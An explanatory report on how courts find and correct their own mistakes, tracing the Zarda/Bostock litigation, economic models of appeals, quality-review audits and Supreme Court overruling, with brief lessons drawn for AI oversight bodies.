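# How courts correct their own mistakes, and what AI oversight bodies can learn from them

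## What counts as a mistake by a court, and who can correct it?

A court settles disputes by applying rules to particular cases. Sometimes it decides a case wrongly, and occasionally the rule itself is wrong. Legal systems have, over centuries, developed ways to correct both kinds of mistake. A losing party can appeal to a higher court, a court can overrule its own earlier decisions, and lawmakers can pass a statute that changes the rule. The bodies that now write safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) will also make mistakes and have much less practice correcting them, so they can learn from the courts' record, including the corrections that came decades late.

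The federal courts of the United States have three levels. District courts hold the trials. Above them are thirteen courts of appeals, twelve of which each cover a region called a circuit, while the thirteenth hears cases on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country. The Supreme Court is at the top, but it decides so few cases that an appeals court makes the final decision on most questions of federal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, the Supreme Court received 3,856 filings in its 2024 term and decided 68 argued cases. The twelve regional appeals courts decided about 24,000 appeals on the merits in fiscal year 2025 and published 3,420 opinions that bind later courts in the same circuit.

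### One dispute, four sets of judges

In the summer of 2010 Donald Zarda, a gay man, worked as a skydiving instructor for Altitude Express, a company on Long Island. Instructors jump strapped to their clients, and Zarda sometimes told women that he was gay to make them feel less awkward. One client complained that he had touched her inappropriately and then used his sexual orientation as an excuse, and the company fired him. Zarda denied touching her inappropriately and said he was fired for mentioning that he was gay, according to *Zarda v. Altitude Express, Inc* (2018), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. He sued that September under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" a worker's sex. The issue for the next decade was whether those words cover sexual orientation.

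**The trial court.** A district court hears the witnesses, establishes the facts and applies the law as higher courts have laid it down. It cannot change that law. In *Simonton v. Runyon* (2000), the Second Circuit had held that Title VII does not cover sexual orientation, so Judge Joseph Bianco dismissed Zarda's Title VII claim in March 2014. He let a separate claim under New York law continue. The *Joint Appendix* (2019), the parties' printed record of the case, covers the later steps. Zarda died, and his estate took over the suit in December 2014. In August 2015 the estate asked Bianco to reconsider because the federal agency that enforces Title VII had just reversed its position and decided that the statute covers sexual orientation. Bianco refused because *Simonton* still bound him. A jury then heard the New York claim and found for the company.

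The losing side in a federal trial normally has a right to appeal, according to the U.S. Courts' public guide, *Appeals*. A panel of three judges hears the case, and the judges do not choose which cases they get. They do not hear witnesses or take new evidence. They can correct the trial judge freely on the law but have much less room on the facts. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52, as reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), a trial judge's factual findings stand unless they are "clearly erroneous". A panel also cannot overturn an earlier panel's decision. In April 2017 the three judges in Zarda's appeal declined to revisit *Simonton*, saying that only the whole court could overturn it.

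**The full court.** A majority of a circuit's active judges can vote to rehear a case *en banc* (before the full court or a large part of it), but they seldom do. Under the appellate rules that the Supreme Court (2024) adopted, en banc rehearing "is not favored". It ordinarily requires that the panel's decision conflict with another ruling of the same court, another appeals court or the Supreme Court, or that the case raise a question of exceptional importance. The Second Circuit voted to rehear Zarda's case in May 2017. In February 2018, ten of the thirteen judges who sat agreed that Title VII covers sexual orientation, and the court overruled *Simonton*. Two of the ten, Dennis Jacobs and Robert Sack, had sat on the panel that left *Simonton* in place ten months earlier.

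The full court set aside the judgment on the Title VII claim and sent that claim back to the trial court, without deciding whether Altitude Express had discriminated against anyone. The jury's verdict on the New York claim stood, but it did not settle the federal claim because the jury had applied a stricter test of causation than Title VII requires.

**The Supreme Court.** In May 2018, the company asked the Supreme Court for *certiorari*, the Court's discretionary decision to hear a case. The Justices agreed nearly eleven months later, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Altitude Express, Inc. v. Melissa Zarda* (2018). They wanted to settle a circuit split, in which appeals courts apply different rules to the same question, and that is a typical reason for taking a case. Under Rule 10 of the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), the Justices rarely grant review because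 a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a rule that it had stated correctly. In June 2020, almost ten years after Zarda sued and more than five years after he died, the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) upheld the Second Circuit's ruling by six votes to three. No other court can review that decision, but Congress could change the result by amending Title VII, and the Supreme Court could one day overrule itself.

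### Why two courts refused to fix the rule

Both the trial judge and the panel left *Simonton* in place because of precedent. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or must take into account, and *stare decisis* (Latin for standing by things decided) is the practice of following such decisions even when the court might now decide otherwise. A Congressional Research Service report on how the Supreme Court treats its own precedents distinguishes two kinds of stare decisis. Under vertical stare decisis, a lower court must strictly follow the decisions of the courts above it. Under horizontal stare decisis, a court generally follows its own earlier decisions, with some exceptions.

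The appeals courts also have their own rule, the "law of the circuit". The first published panel decision on a question binds every later panel of that circuit until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it, or Congress changes the statute. The three judges who happen to hear a question first can therefore decide it for the whole circuit. *Simonton* governed three states for almost eighteen years. In March 2017 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, in the southeast, rejected a claim much like Zarda's because a 1979 decision bound it.

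Courts deliberately keep some decisions that they suspect are wrong, and they give several reasons for doing so. People can plan around a stable rule. Judges and litigants do not have to argue every question afresh, and parties who can predict the outcome may settle. Courts also worry about their legitimacy, since a court that changes the law whenever its members change looks like a committee voting its preferences. The Supreme Court therefore asks for a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", before it overrules a precedent. Disagreeing with the old reasoning is not supposed to be enough.

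### Wrong results, wrong rules and outdated rules

It helps to separate three things that people call judicial mistakes, because different people are in a position to notice them.

A **wrong result** is a bad outcome in one case under a sound rule. In 1948 the Supreme Court reversed five convictions from Forsyth County, North Carolina, because the county had kept Black citizens off its juries for many years, as Justice Hugo Black recalled in his dissent in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The rule against racial exclusion from juries was long established, but the county had not obeyed it. The Court needed only to reverse the convictions, not change the rule.

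A **wrong rule** is one that was mistaken from the day a court adopted it. *Simonton* is an example, at least on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Bostock*. The majority asked what the words of Title VII ordinarily meant in 1964, when Congress passed the Act. It reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is punishing him for something it would accept in a woman, and so is acting partly because of his sex. If the words meant that all along, every court that held otherwise had misread the statute.

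An **outdated rule** was sound, or at least defensible, until circumstances changed. For decades the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a retailer collect sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. The Court adopted that rule in the age of mail-order catalogues and abandoned it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), after much shopping had moved online. Pure examples are hard to find, though. The *Wayfair* majority thought the rule was already wrong in 1992, when the Court last reaffirmed it, and that the internet had made the error much more harmful.

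Whether a rule was wrong from the start or became outdated often depends on who is describing it. In *Bostock*, the majority presented its reading as the original meaning of the statute. The Second Circuit, which had reached the same result two years earlier, wrote that "legal doctrine evolves" (doctrine is the body of rules that courts build up through their decisions) and pointed to new rulings elsewhere and to arguments it had not heard before. The three dissenters in *Bostock* did not accept that there had been an error. The distinction still matters in practice, because a careful reader can find a wrong rule by rereading the original decision, but rereading will not reveal an outdated rule, whose fault lies in what has happened since.

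### No answer key

Reversals are the easiest sign of error to count, but a higher court can reverse a judge who made no mistake, so a court's reversal rate is not its error rate. In Zarda's case, a higher court set aside Judge Bianco's ruling even though he had applied the law of his circuit as he was supposed to. If he had ignored *Simonton* in 2015, he would have reached the answer that the Supreme Court endorsed five years later, but he would have broken the rules.

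Justice Robert Jackson argued in *Brown v. Allen* that when a higher court reverses a lower one, this does not prove that the higher court does better justice. The case joined suits by four Black prisoners whom North Carolina courts had sentenced to death. The prisoners claimed that racism had tainted the selection of their juries, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*. One issue was how freely federal judges may re-examine convictions that state courts have already upheld, and Jackson wanted them to do it rarely. Whenever one court reviews another, he wrote, it reverses some percentage of the decisions, which reflects a difference in outlook between two sets of people. If there were a "super-Supreme Court", it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own rulings too. He concluded of the Justices that "we are infallible only because we are final."

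Jackson's remark is hard to refute, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check the courts' decisions against. One can accept it without approving of how he used it, which was to argue for restraint in a case the prisoners lost.

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) argues that data on decisions can support objective, if limited, conclusions about how inconsistent judges are with one another, how far the law leaves a question open, and how often judges err. Suppose two judges draw cases at random from the same large pile, and one grants 30 percent of claims while the other grants 50 percent. If every claim has one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the true share of good claims. The data do not show which judge errs more often.

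That method depends on disagreement, so it misses mistakes that judges share. When the Second Circuit looked back at *Simonton*, it listed rulings from eight other circuits that had taken the same side. For years, a survey of the appeals courts would have found near-perfect consistency on a question they were all getting wrong under *Bostock*.

Because there is no independent list of correct answers to check decisions against, this report defines a mistake as a decision that the institution would not make again if it knew the facts, arguments and consequences that have come to light since. The definition covers wrong results, wrong rules and outdated rules. Under it, the mistake was made by the Second Circuit, which set the rule in *Simonton* and later abandoned it, and not by Judge Bianco, who would have had to rule the same way again while *Simonton* was in force.

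The weakness of this definition is that the institution judges its own decisions. A court that is comfortable with an unjust rule makes no mistake by this test, however much harm the rule does. An institution can also stop wanting to repeat a decision because its members have changed, without having learned anything. Justice Lewis Powell warned that without stare decisis the Constitution would be "nothing more than what five Justices say it is", and the definition is open to the same complaint. In 1992 the Supreme Court kept the core of *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting a right to abortion, although several of the Justices who voted to keep it seem to have had real doubts about its reasoning. In 2022 a Court with different members overruled it. By the working definition *Roe* became a mistake in 2022, but the two sides dispute whether the later Justices knew something that the earlier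 ones did not, or only thought differently. The definition is therefore most trustworthy where someone can point to the new information that led the institution to change its view.

It can also apply to institutions that do not judge cases. An AI oversight body is a public or independent body that sets, tests or enforces safety requirements for AI systems. Its oversight standards are the tests, thresholds and requirements that it applies, such as a test that a model must pass before its developer releases it. An adjudicative institution (a court, a tribunal or an agency board that decides disputes) works after the event, on disputes that others bring to it. The Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, so the Second Circuit had to satisfy itself that it was not giving Zarda's estate an advisory opinion before it could rule on Title VII. An oversight body writes requirements before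 anyone has been hurt, sometimes for systems that nobody has built yet, and it can take up a question without waiting for a plaintiff. Because it works in advance and the systems it tests can change a great deal within a year, its mistakes are likely to include many outdated rules.

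## How do courts find errors, and which errors do they miss?

Courts rarely look for their own mistakes. They wait for the losing party to complain, as Zarda and then his estate did, and a higher court examines that one case. This saves courts effort because the person with the most reason to notice a mistake is the one who looks for it. But it misses the many mistakes that nobody has both a reason and a right to complain about.

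### Why leave it to the loser?

The standard account of why appeals help correct errors comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), he asked why a legal system should pay for a second court when it could spend the same money on better trials. He answered that losing parties know more than the state about which judgments are wrong. They sat through the trial, and their lawyers can usually tell whether the judge misread a rule or ignored an argument, while the state has thousands of judgments on file and no way of knowing which ones contain errors.

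An appeals court that is any good reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones. An appeal is therefore worth more to a party whom the trial court wronged than to one who deserved to lose. If the price of appealing falls between those two values, the wronged will pay it and the others will stay away. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, put the condition in one line. Let Rc be what a party can expect to gain by appealing a wrong decision, Rn what a party can expect to gain by appealing a right one, c the party's own cost of appealing, and f a fee that the court charges. Only the wronged appeal when

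Rc > c + f > Rn

Because Rc is larger than Rn, some fee will always do this. Where lawyers are so expensive that even wronged litigants give up, a subsidy has the same effect.

Suppose 1,000 people lose at trial, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. The appeals court reverses 80 percent of wrong decisions and, by mistake, 10 percent of right ones. A reversal is worth $100,000 to the person who appeals. An appeal costs that person $5,000 and the public $10,000.

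A wronged party can expect to gain $80,000 from an appeal, and a party who deserved to lose can expect $10,000. Both sums are more than the $5,000 an appeal costs them, so without a fee all 1,000 people appeal. The court corrects 80 errors, but it also reverses 90 of the 900 correct decisions. The public spends $10 million, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 110.

Adding a fee between $5,000 and $75,000 would raise the total cost of an appeal above $10,000, so the 900 would not appeal, but keep it under $80,000, so the 100 still would.

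| Arrangement | Appeals heard | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | $0 |
| Appeals without a fee | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 110 | $10 million |
| Fee between $5,000 and $75,000 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | $1 million |

Rehearing every case creates more errors than it corrects here, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the court is only eight times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. Rehearing every case does more harm when the trial courts are more accurate.

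Shavell also asks about spending the money on trials instead. In this example, a million dollars spread over 1,000 trials would buy $1,000 of extra care in each, and that care would have to prevent 80 of the 100 errors to do as well as the appeals court. Each appeal costs a total of $15,000, not counting the other side's lawyers, and succeeds 80 percent of the time when the decision was wrong, so it is worth holding only if correcting the error is worth more than $18,750 to society.

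### Would judges cooperate?

Edward Schwartz thought the scheme would collapse. In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), he pointed out that Shavell treats appeals judges as automatons who reverse at fixed rates, regardless of who appeals. If the fee works and only wronged parties appeal, a judge who understands this will reverse every time. But then a party who deserved to lose can also appeal, paying at most $80,000 in the example for a certain $100,000. Everyone appeals, and the fee no longer separates wronged parties from the rest.

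Shavell had seen this difficulty. He answered that appeals judges decide on the trial record and should not infer anything from the mere fact that someone appealed. Civil procedure teachers he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps itself reversible error, for a judge to give that fact as a reason. Schwartz had already replied in his comment that a rule telling judges to ignore something they know is, in game-theory terms, not subgame perfect, meaning that judges would have no reason to follow it when the time came.

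Schwartz's logic seems right. But judges follow many rules about what they may not consider, and American appeals judges plainly do not treat an appeal as proof of error, since they uphold most of the decisions they review. This only weakly supports Shavell, because so many hopeless cases reach these judges that an appeal is little evidence of error anyway. The disagreement would matter in practice only if courts charged a fee high enough to separate strong appeals from hopeless ones, and the fees they charge are nominal.

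Schwartz also objected that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that arrive at trial as given. Plaintiffs know things about their claims too, so if the state can discourage weak appeals, it might also discourage weak lawsuits. Improving trials would then no longer require spending more on every case. To the extent that this would work, the comparison in the example overstates the advantage of appeals. Shavell replied that even if only people with good claims sued, trial judges could still err in deciding how much to award or how severely to punish.

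### A quick look before a full appeal

Fees have more ordinary problems. To set one properly, the state needs to know what appeals cost everyone and what a reversal is worth, and many people think it unfair to charge high fees for access to a court. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) accepted that these obstacles are substantial and proposed discretionary review as another way to sort cases. Under this system, which the US Supreme Court uses, judges first read a short request and then decide whether to hear the appeal.

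In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a quick review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The quick review shows whether the appeal has a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of reversal. At 90 percent, the appeal has an expected value of $225,000, a net gain of $125,000 after its cost. At 10 percent, the expected value is only $25,000, so the appeal is not worth holding.

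For a losing litigant with a 30 percent chance of winning on appeal, a direct appeal would be worth $75,000 on average, which is less than it costs. A quick review has a 25 percent chance of a favorable result, so it is worth a quarter of $125,000, or $31,250, which exceeds its $20,000 cost. At a starting chance of 80 percent, going straight to appeal is better, because the review would almost certainly lead to a full appeal anyway and most of the $20,000 would be wasted. Shavell found that cases below about 23 percent should end, cases between 23 and 69 percent should go to quick review, and stronger cases should go straight to appeal.

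Courts give losers either a right to a full appeal or a right to ask for one. Only the loser knows which group the case belongs in, so the loser should choose between the two, but Shavell found no legal system that offers both.

Losing parties would not decide whether to appeal exactly as society would like. In the example, an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant might pay $40,000 while the opponent and the court pay the rest. The appellant would then appeal whenever the chance of success is above 16 percent, although without quick review an appeal is worth its full cost only above 40 percent.

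The proposal depends on how well a court can judge a case from a short request. Shavell supposes that about a quarter of ordinary appeals succeed. He then imagines a fairly good screen, under which 70 percent of the appeals the court lets through would succeed, and 15 percent of those it turns away would have succeeded. The screen would spare losers a full appeal 82 percent of the time, but the many cases turned away would include about half of the appeals that would have won. Some losers would accept that trade to save money, though a court that cared mainly about catching errors might not want to offer it.

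### What the threat of appeal does at trial

Appeals courts can prevent mistakes as well as repair them, because judges dislike being reversed. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled a judge who would like to depart from the correct decision and two opposing parties who can both appeal. Say the correct award is $100,000 and an appeal costs $5,000. If the judge awards $130,000, the defendant appeals and wins. If the judge awards $105,000, the defendant has nothing to gain from appealing. So the judge stops at $105,000, and in the simplest version of the model nobody appeals.

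This works better for large errors than for small ones, because a judge can get away with mistakes smaller than the cost of an appeal. With several levels of court, those costs add up. If two successive appeals cost $5,000 each, the trial judge can stray up to $10,000 from what the highest court would have wanted. A system may therefore have few appeals because its judges are careful or because appeals cost too much.

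The prospect of review can also make trial judges careless. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models a decision-maker in a criminal court who cares about both the harm done by a wrong verdict and the embarrassment of a reversal. Suppose a judge gives an uncorrected error a weight of 100 and a reversal a weight of 20, and the appeals court catches 80 percent of errors. The average weight of an error then falls from 100 without appeals to 36 with them. A judge who cares more about justice than about being reversed therefore has less reason to work hard, since the appeals court will probably fix the mistake. If the judge gave a reversal a weight of 150 instead, the average would rise to 140 and the judge would try harder. The model also included the effect of verdicts on crime, and the net result could go either way.

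Feess and Sarel (2018), in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, added that appeals raise trial judges' effort if careful work at trial helps the appeals court reach the right answer. Their experiment supported this, as well as the idea that the risk of losing reputation motivates judges. Judges may also save their effort for cases they expect to be appealed. Case records from one German trial court suggest that judges worked less hard on cases that were unlikely to be appealed.

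### How many appeals, and how many succeed

The federal appeals courts received 41,824 appeals in the year to September 2025 and had 33,748 pending at the end of it (U.S. Courts, 2025). Figures for each circuit in the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026) add up to about 44,200 appeals in the year to June 2026. The courts closed roughly 40,700 that year, about 59 percent on the merits and most of the rest on procedural grounds.

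Few appellants win. In the year to September 2025, U.S. federal appeals courts reversed 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided on the merits (U.S. Courts, 2025). The rate was 11.5 percent in ordinary civil suits between private parties and 4.7 percent in private prisoner petitions. These figures somewhat understate how often appellants succeed, because the official tables count partial reversals as affirmances.

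The national reversal rate in criminal appeals was 7.5 percent, but in the D.C. Circuit, which covers Washington, it was 86.9 percent. That court accounted for 153 of the country's 521 criminal reversals, and without it the national rate falls to about 5.4 percent. Its rate was probably so high because in January 2025 President Trump pardoned people whom juries had convicted over the attack on the Capitol, many of whom had appeals pending. If so, most of that court's "reversals" had nothing to do with a judge's mistake.

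How often losers appeal is harder to determine, and the best federal figures are old. Shavell's 2010 article cites the legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg's work on 1987 to 1996, when appeals amounted to about 11 percent of cases filed in federal trial courts and about 41 percent of cases that reached a judgment. In state courts, appeals amounted to less than 1 percent of cases filed in 2005, probably because so many state cases are small or uncontested.

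Appeals also take time. In the year to September 2025, the median time to a final decision was 9.9 months from the notice of appeal and 33.9 months from the start of the lawsuit, according to U.S. Courts (2025). In the following year's figures, the median appeal took 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the upper Midwest and Arkansas, and 15.9 months in the Second.

In the worked example, the appeals court reverses 80 percent of the cases it hears when the fee deters weak appeals, and 17 percent when there is no fee. The reversal rate in the federal courts is lower still, so losing parties in the United States evidently often appeal decisions that were correct. A convicted defendant with a free lawyer, for example, has little reason not to appeal, even when the chances are poor.

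Other countries report very different rates. Around 2004 to 2007, appeals courts reversed 51 percent of the cases they heard in France, 46 percent in Spain and 52 percent in Germany, according to figures Shavell compiled. The countries count differently, and a first appeal in continental Europe can often reopen the facts as well as the law, so these rates don't show that French trial judges are several times worse than American ones.

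### The cases that never arrive

If a case settles before judgment, there is no judgment to appeal, even if the judge made an error. Some losers also settle after the trial, giving up their appeal in return for money. This may be a sensible bargain for the two parties, but it can affect other people. If a company fears that a higher court will strike down a rule that benefits it, it can pay the one person challenging the rule to settle, and the rule stays in force for everyone else.

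Many others who lose do not appeal. A tenant who wrongly loses $3,000 will not spend $5,000 to get it back, and some countries, including France, do not allow appeals below a certain value. Money is not the only factor. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) models what the trial court's judgment is worth to each side while an appeal is pending, and finds that plaintiffs in civil cases are reluctant to appeal, while civil defendants and convicted criminals lean towards appealing. In the model, if losers are pessimistic enough about their chances, appeals courts will correct few errors and do little to discipline judges, however good the courts are at spotting mistakes.

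The side that starts out stronger may gain more from the possibility of appeal. In Friehe and Wohlschlegel's model (*Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, 2019), this possibility raises the favourite's chance of winning, because the favourite has more reason than the underdog to put effort into the first round. That does no harm when the favourite deserves to win, but it makes a wrong result more likely when the side is favoured only because it has better lawyers.

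People cannot appeal a decision if they never find out that it went against them. This is a minor problem for courts but a much larger one for AI oversight, where people may not know that a system has harmed them.

### Facts that higher courts leave alone

Higher courts also miss errors because they defer to trial courts on the facts. In Zarda's case, three sets of judges heard the case after the trial court, and none of them decided what had happened on the jump.

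This deference makes sense because trial courts spend their time and money on evidence, and appeals judges would often do worse. As a result, an appeals court will uphold a finding that is wrong but plausible. It also cannot do much about a witness who lied convincingly, or about evidence that nobody discovered in time.

DNA testing has given researchers a rare chance to see how often courts miss wrongful convictions. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the law professor Brandon Garrett traced the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Courts had already heard appeals from many of them. In cases with written decisions, the reversal rate was about 14 percent, no higher than for comparable rape and murder convictions, so the appeals courts were not identifying the innocent. Few of the prisoners had challenged the evidence that convicted them,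 and courts almost always rejected those challenges.

These cases are not typical, since they had to leave behind biological evidence that somebody could test years later. But the study, unlike the official statistics, draws on independent knowledge of the right answer. It suggests that criminal appeals are poor at finding factual mistakes, even extremely serious ones.

### When only one side can appeal

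Shavell's judge who stops at $105,000 knows that the defendant will appeal an award that is too high and the plaintiff one that is too low. If only one party could appeal, the judge could err in that party's favor without limit. Shavell gave the example of disability and retirement benefits in the United States, where an applicant who loses can challenge the decision but nobody appeals an award. The threat of appeal therefore discourages mistaken refusals but not mistaken grants.

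The US Constitution forbids the government to try a person twice for the same offence, so prosecutors cannot appeal when a jury acquits. France, by contrast, has allowed both the prosecutor and the defendant to appeal verdicts in serious criminal cases since 2001, as Chopard and colleagues noted. *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* (1990), by the Yale law professor Kate Stith, examines the consequences of the US rule.

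Suppose that trial judges disagree about how to explain self-defence to a jury, and some explanations are too hard on the defendant while others are too generous. If a harsh explanation leads to a conviction, the defendant appeals and a higher court can correct it, but if a generous one leads to an acquittal, the case is over. Appeals therefore remove the mistakes that hurt defendants and leave the ones that help them. Judges who want to avoid reversal also learn that the generous version is safe where the law is unclear. Over time, the rules that juries hear can drift towards the defence even if no judge intends it.

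Several things slow the drift. An appeals court that upholds a conviction can approve the stricter explanation, and its ruling then binds the trial judges below it. Prosecutors can appeal some rulings before the verdict, such as an order to exclude evidence. Appeals judges also see only people already found guilty, which may make them slow to find fault with the trial. So the total effect on doctrine is hard to predict. The effect on individual errors is much clearer, because no appeal will correct a mistaken acquittal.

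One can defend the ban on retrying acquitted defendants. Most people would rather see a guilty person go free than an innocent one in prison, and the ban protects people from a government that could otherwise keep trying until it won. But these reasons for tolerating wrongful acquittals don't show that they are rare. A court that learns of its errors only through appeals can't find out how common they are, because it receives an error signal, meaning an observable event that suggests a decision is wrong, only when a defendant appeals a conviction.

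### Audits that need no complaint

Courts could also check some decisions at random, whether or not anybody has complained. Shavell's 2006 article compares such checks with appeals. Both can discipline judges, but random checks work only if they are carried out, whereas the threat of appeal can work without the expense of an actual appeal. Random checks also don't use what the parties know about their case.

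In the worked example, random checks are an expensive way to correct errors. Suppose the court rehears a random 5 percent of the 1,000 decisions at the same $10,000 each. It spends $500,000, rehears about 5 of the 100 wrong decisions, and corrects 4 of them. It also reverses four or five decisions that were right. Appeals with a fee corrected 80 errors for twice the money.

Reviewing 50 cases drawn at random from a court's 1,000 gives a rough estimate of how often the court gets things wrong, including cases where the winner should have lost. The cases that losers choose to appeal reveal little about the rest.

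For nearly fifteen years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a sample of its judges' decisions for legal errors before issuing them. The Board is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and its judges decide appeals from veterans whom the department has refused benefits. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 percent of the judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found an error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it. The program was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court reversed.

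Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus evaluated the program in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board chose cases for attorney review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions were alike on average, and any later difference between them must have come from the review. There was almost no difference. Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and the court above the Board reversed them about as often. The sample was large enough to rule out a sizeable effect.

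Their explanation is that the Board also used the review to measure its own performance. Each error that the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported, so the Board had reason to define errors narrowly. It regularly reported accuracy above 90 percent while the court above it sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, since veterans appealed only a small share of decisions and presumably chose weak ones. But if the attorneys had been catching the kind of mistake that the court objected to, the decisions they reviewed would have done better there than unreviewed ones, and they did not.

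The study measured success by appeals and reversals, but the department cannot appeal when the Board rules for a veteran, so the results would not show it if the attorneys caught many mistaken awards. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions also cannot show whether the possibility of review made judges more careful in every case. Still, the finding ought to worry anyone who plans to use audits to make up for missing complaints. The Board had random selection, full-time reviewers and a chance to fix each mistake before it did harm, and the program still failed at one of its main aims, apparently because the people running it also had to report the score.

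### Comparing judges with one another

Fischman's comparison of judges who draw similar cases is a cheaper check that needs no reviewer at all.

Asylum cases in the United States provide the best-known example. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag collected about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges for *Refugee Roulette* (2007). To keep the cases similar, they compared applicants from the same country in the same court. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. If the two judges drew comparable cases, then by Fischman's reasoning their error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points.

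The comparison is imperfect because applicants from the same country can have quite different stories, only some have lawyers, and a few judges may have had unusual caseloads. Even so, it is hard to believe these differences explain a gap of that size.

Unlike in benefit cases and acquittals, both sides here could appeal: a rejected applicant could go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and so could the government when it lost. There were still gaps between judges, because an appeals tribunal that reviews one file at a time sees a reasonable-looking refusal or grant and can't tell from the file that another judge in the same court would have decided the other way.

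## When does a high court overrule itself?

Lower courts cannot correct a bad rule on appeal if it came from the Supreme Court, because the rule binds them. Only the Justices can overrule it, meaning declare that it is no longer law, and they rarely do. The Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, published in April 2026, counted 29,202 rulings between the Court's founding and its 2024 term, of which 236, or 0.8 percent, overturned an earlier decision.

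### What the Justices ask

In *Janus* (2018), which ended compulsory union fees for public employees, the Court listed five factors it considers when deciding whether to overrule a precedent. The Congressional Research Service gives example cases for each factor.

The quality of the earlier reasoning comes first. *Janus* overruled a 1977 decision that had allowed the fees, partly because the earlier Court had relied on cases in which the government merely permitted private employers to make such arrangements. Criticism of a decision's reasoning is hard to tell apart from disagreement with its result, and lawyers now use it constantly. According to Good Morning America's *After Roe ruling, is 'stare decisis' dead?*, an analysis by the law professor Michael Gentithes found that "poor reasoning" had become an "ever-present justification" for trying to overturn precedents.

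Workability is easier for an outsider to check. In 1976 the Court held that Congress could not regulate the wages of state employees in areas of "traditional" government. Lower courts struggled to tell which areas counted, and the Court abandoned the test nine years later in a case about San Antonio's public transport.

The Court also asks how a precedent fits with its other decisions. Later rulings may have removed the precedent's legal basis, or the precedent may be out of line with the rest. When the Court overruled a five-year-old decision on affirmative action in 1995, it said it was restoring the law. But judges can disagree about which decisions are out of line. In 2003 the Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex and overruled a 1986 precedent as inconsistent with two newer decisions. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the two newer decisions were out of line.

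Changed facts mattered in *Wayfair*, where online shopping had raised the states' lost sales tax to as much as $33 billion a year by one estimate. When the Court reaffirmed the core of *Roe* in 1992, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the lead opinion gave two more examples. The Great Depression had discredited the Court's old hostility to minimum wage laws, it said, and a better understanding of racial stigma had discredited *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed segregation. Powe, in *Intragenerational constitutional overruling*, calls this account disingenuous. In his view, the Justices had changed rather than the facts, since Justice John Marshall Harlan had set out the relevant facts in his dissents when the old cases were new, and the later Justices knew the decisions had been wrong from the start.

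Reliance is the one item that counts only in favor of keeping a precedent. A reliance interest is the loss people would suffer if a court changed a rule they had planned around. It weighs most in property and contract law and little in procedure and evidence. In 2000 the Court kept *Miranda*, the 1966 decision behind the warnings that American police give to suspects, despite doubts about its reasoning, because the warnings had become part of "our national culture". In *Janus*, the Court struck down the fees despite the unions' existing contracts. The contracts would soon expire, and the Court had criticized the 1977 decision often enough to put the unions on notice.

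The U.S. Supreme Court has never said whether this list is complete or how much weight each item carries. In 2020 Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that the Court had no "consistent methodology or roadmap", SCOTUSblog reported. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled a 1935 precedent, the Court named four of the five items, leaving out changed facts.

### Settled or right?

The best-known defence of keeping wrong precedents comes from a dissent that urged the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule one. In *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co* (1932), a company that pumped oil from land Oklahoma had set aside to pay for its schools claimed that the federal government could not tax its profits, because the lease served a state function. The majority agreed, following a 1922 precedent called *Gillespie*. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, thought *Gillespie* was wrong. He wrote that standing by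 precedent is usually wise, because in most matters it is more important that a rule be settled than that it be "settled right". He added that this is commonly true even for serious errors, provided that the legislature can correct them.

Congress can correct a court's misreading of a statute by passing another statute, but it cannot correct a misreading of the Constitution that way. Brandeis therefore wanted the Court to approach constitutional questions more as scientists approach theirs, by trial and error. The Court still treats statutory and constitutional precedents differently. Constitutional amendments have overturned only five of its precedents. One was an 1895 decision against the federal income tax, and Brandeis noted that getting that amendment took eighteen years of agitation.

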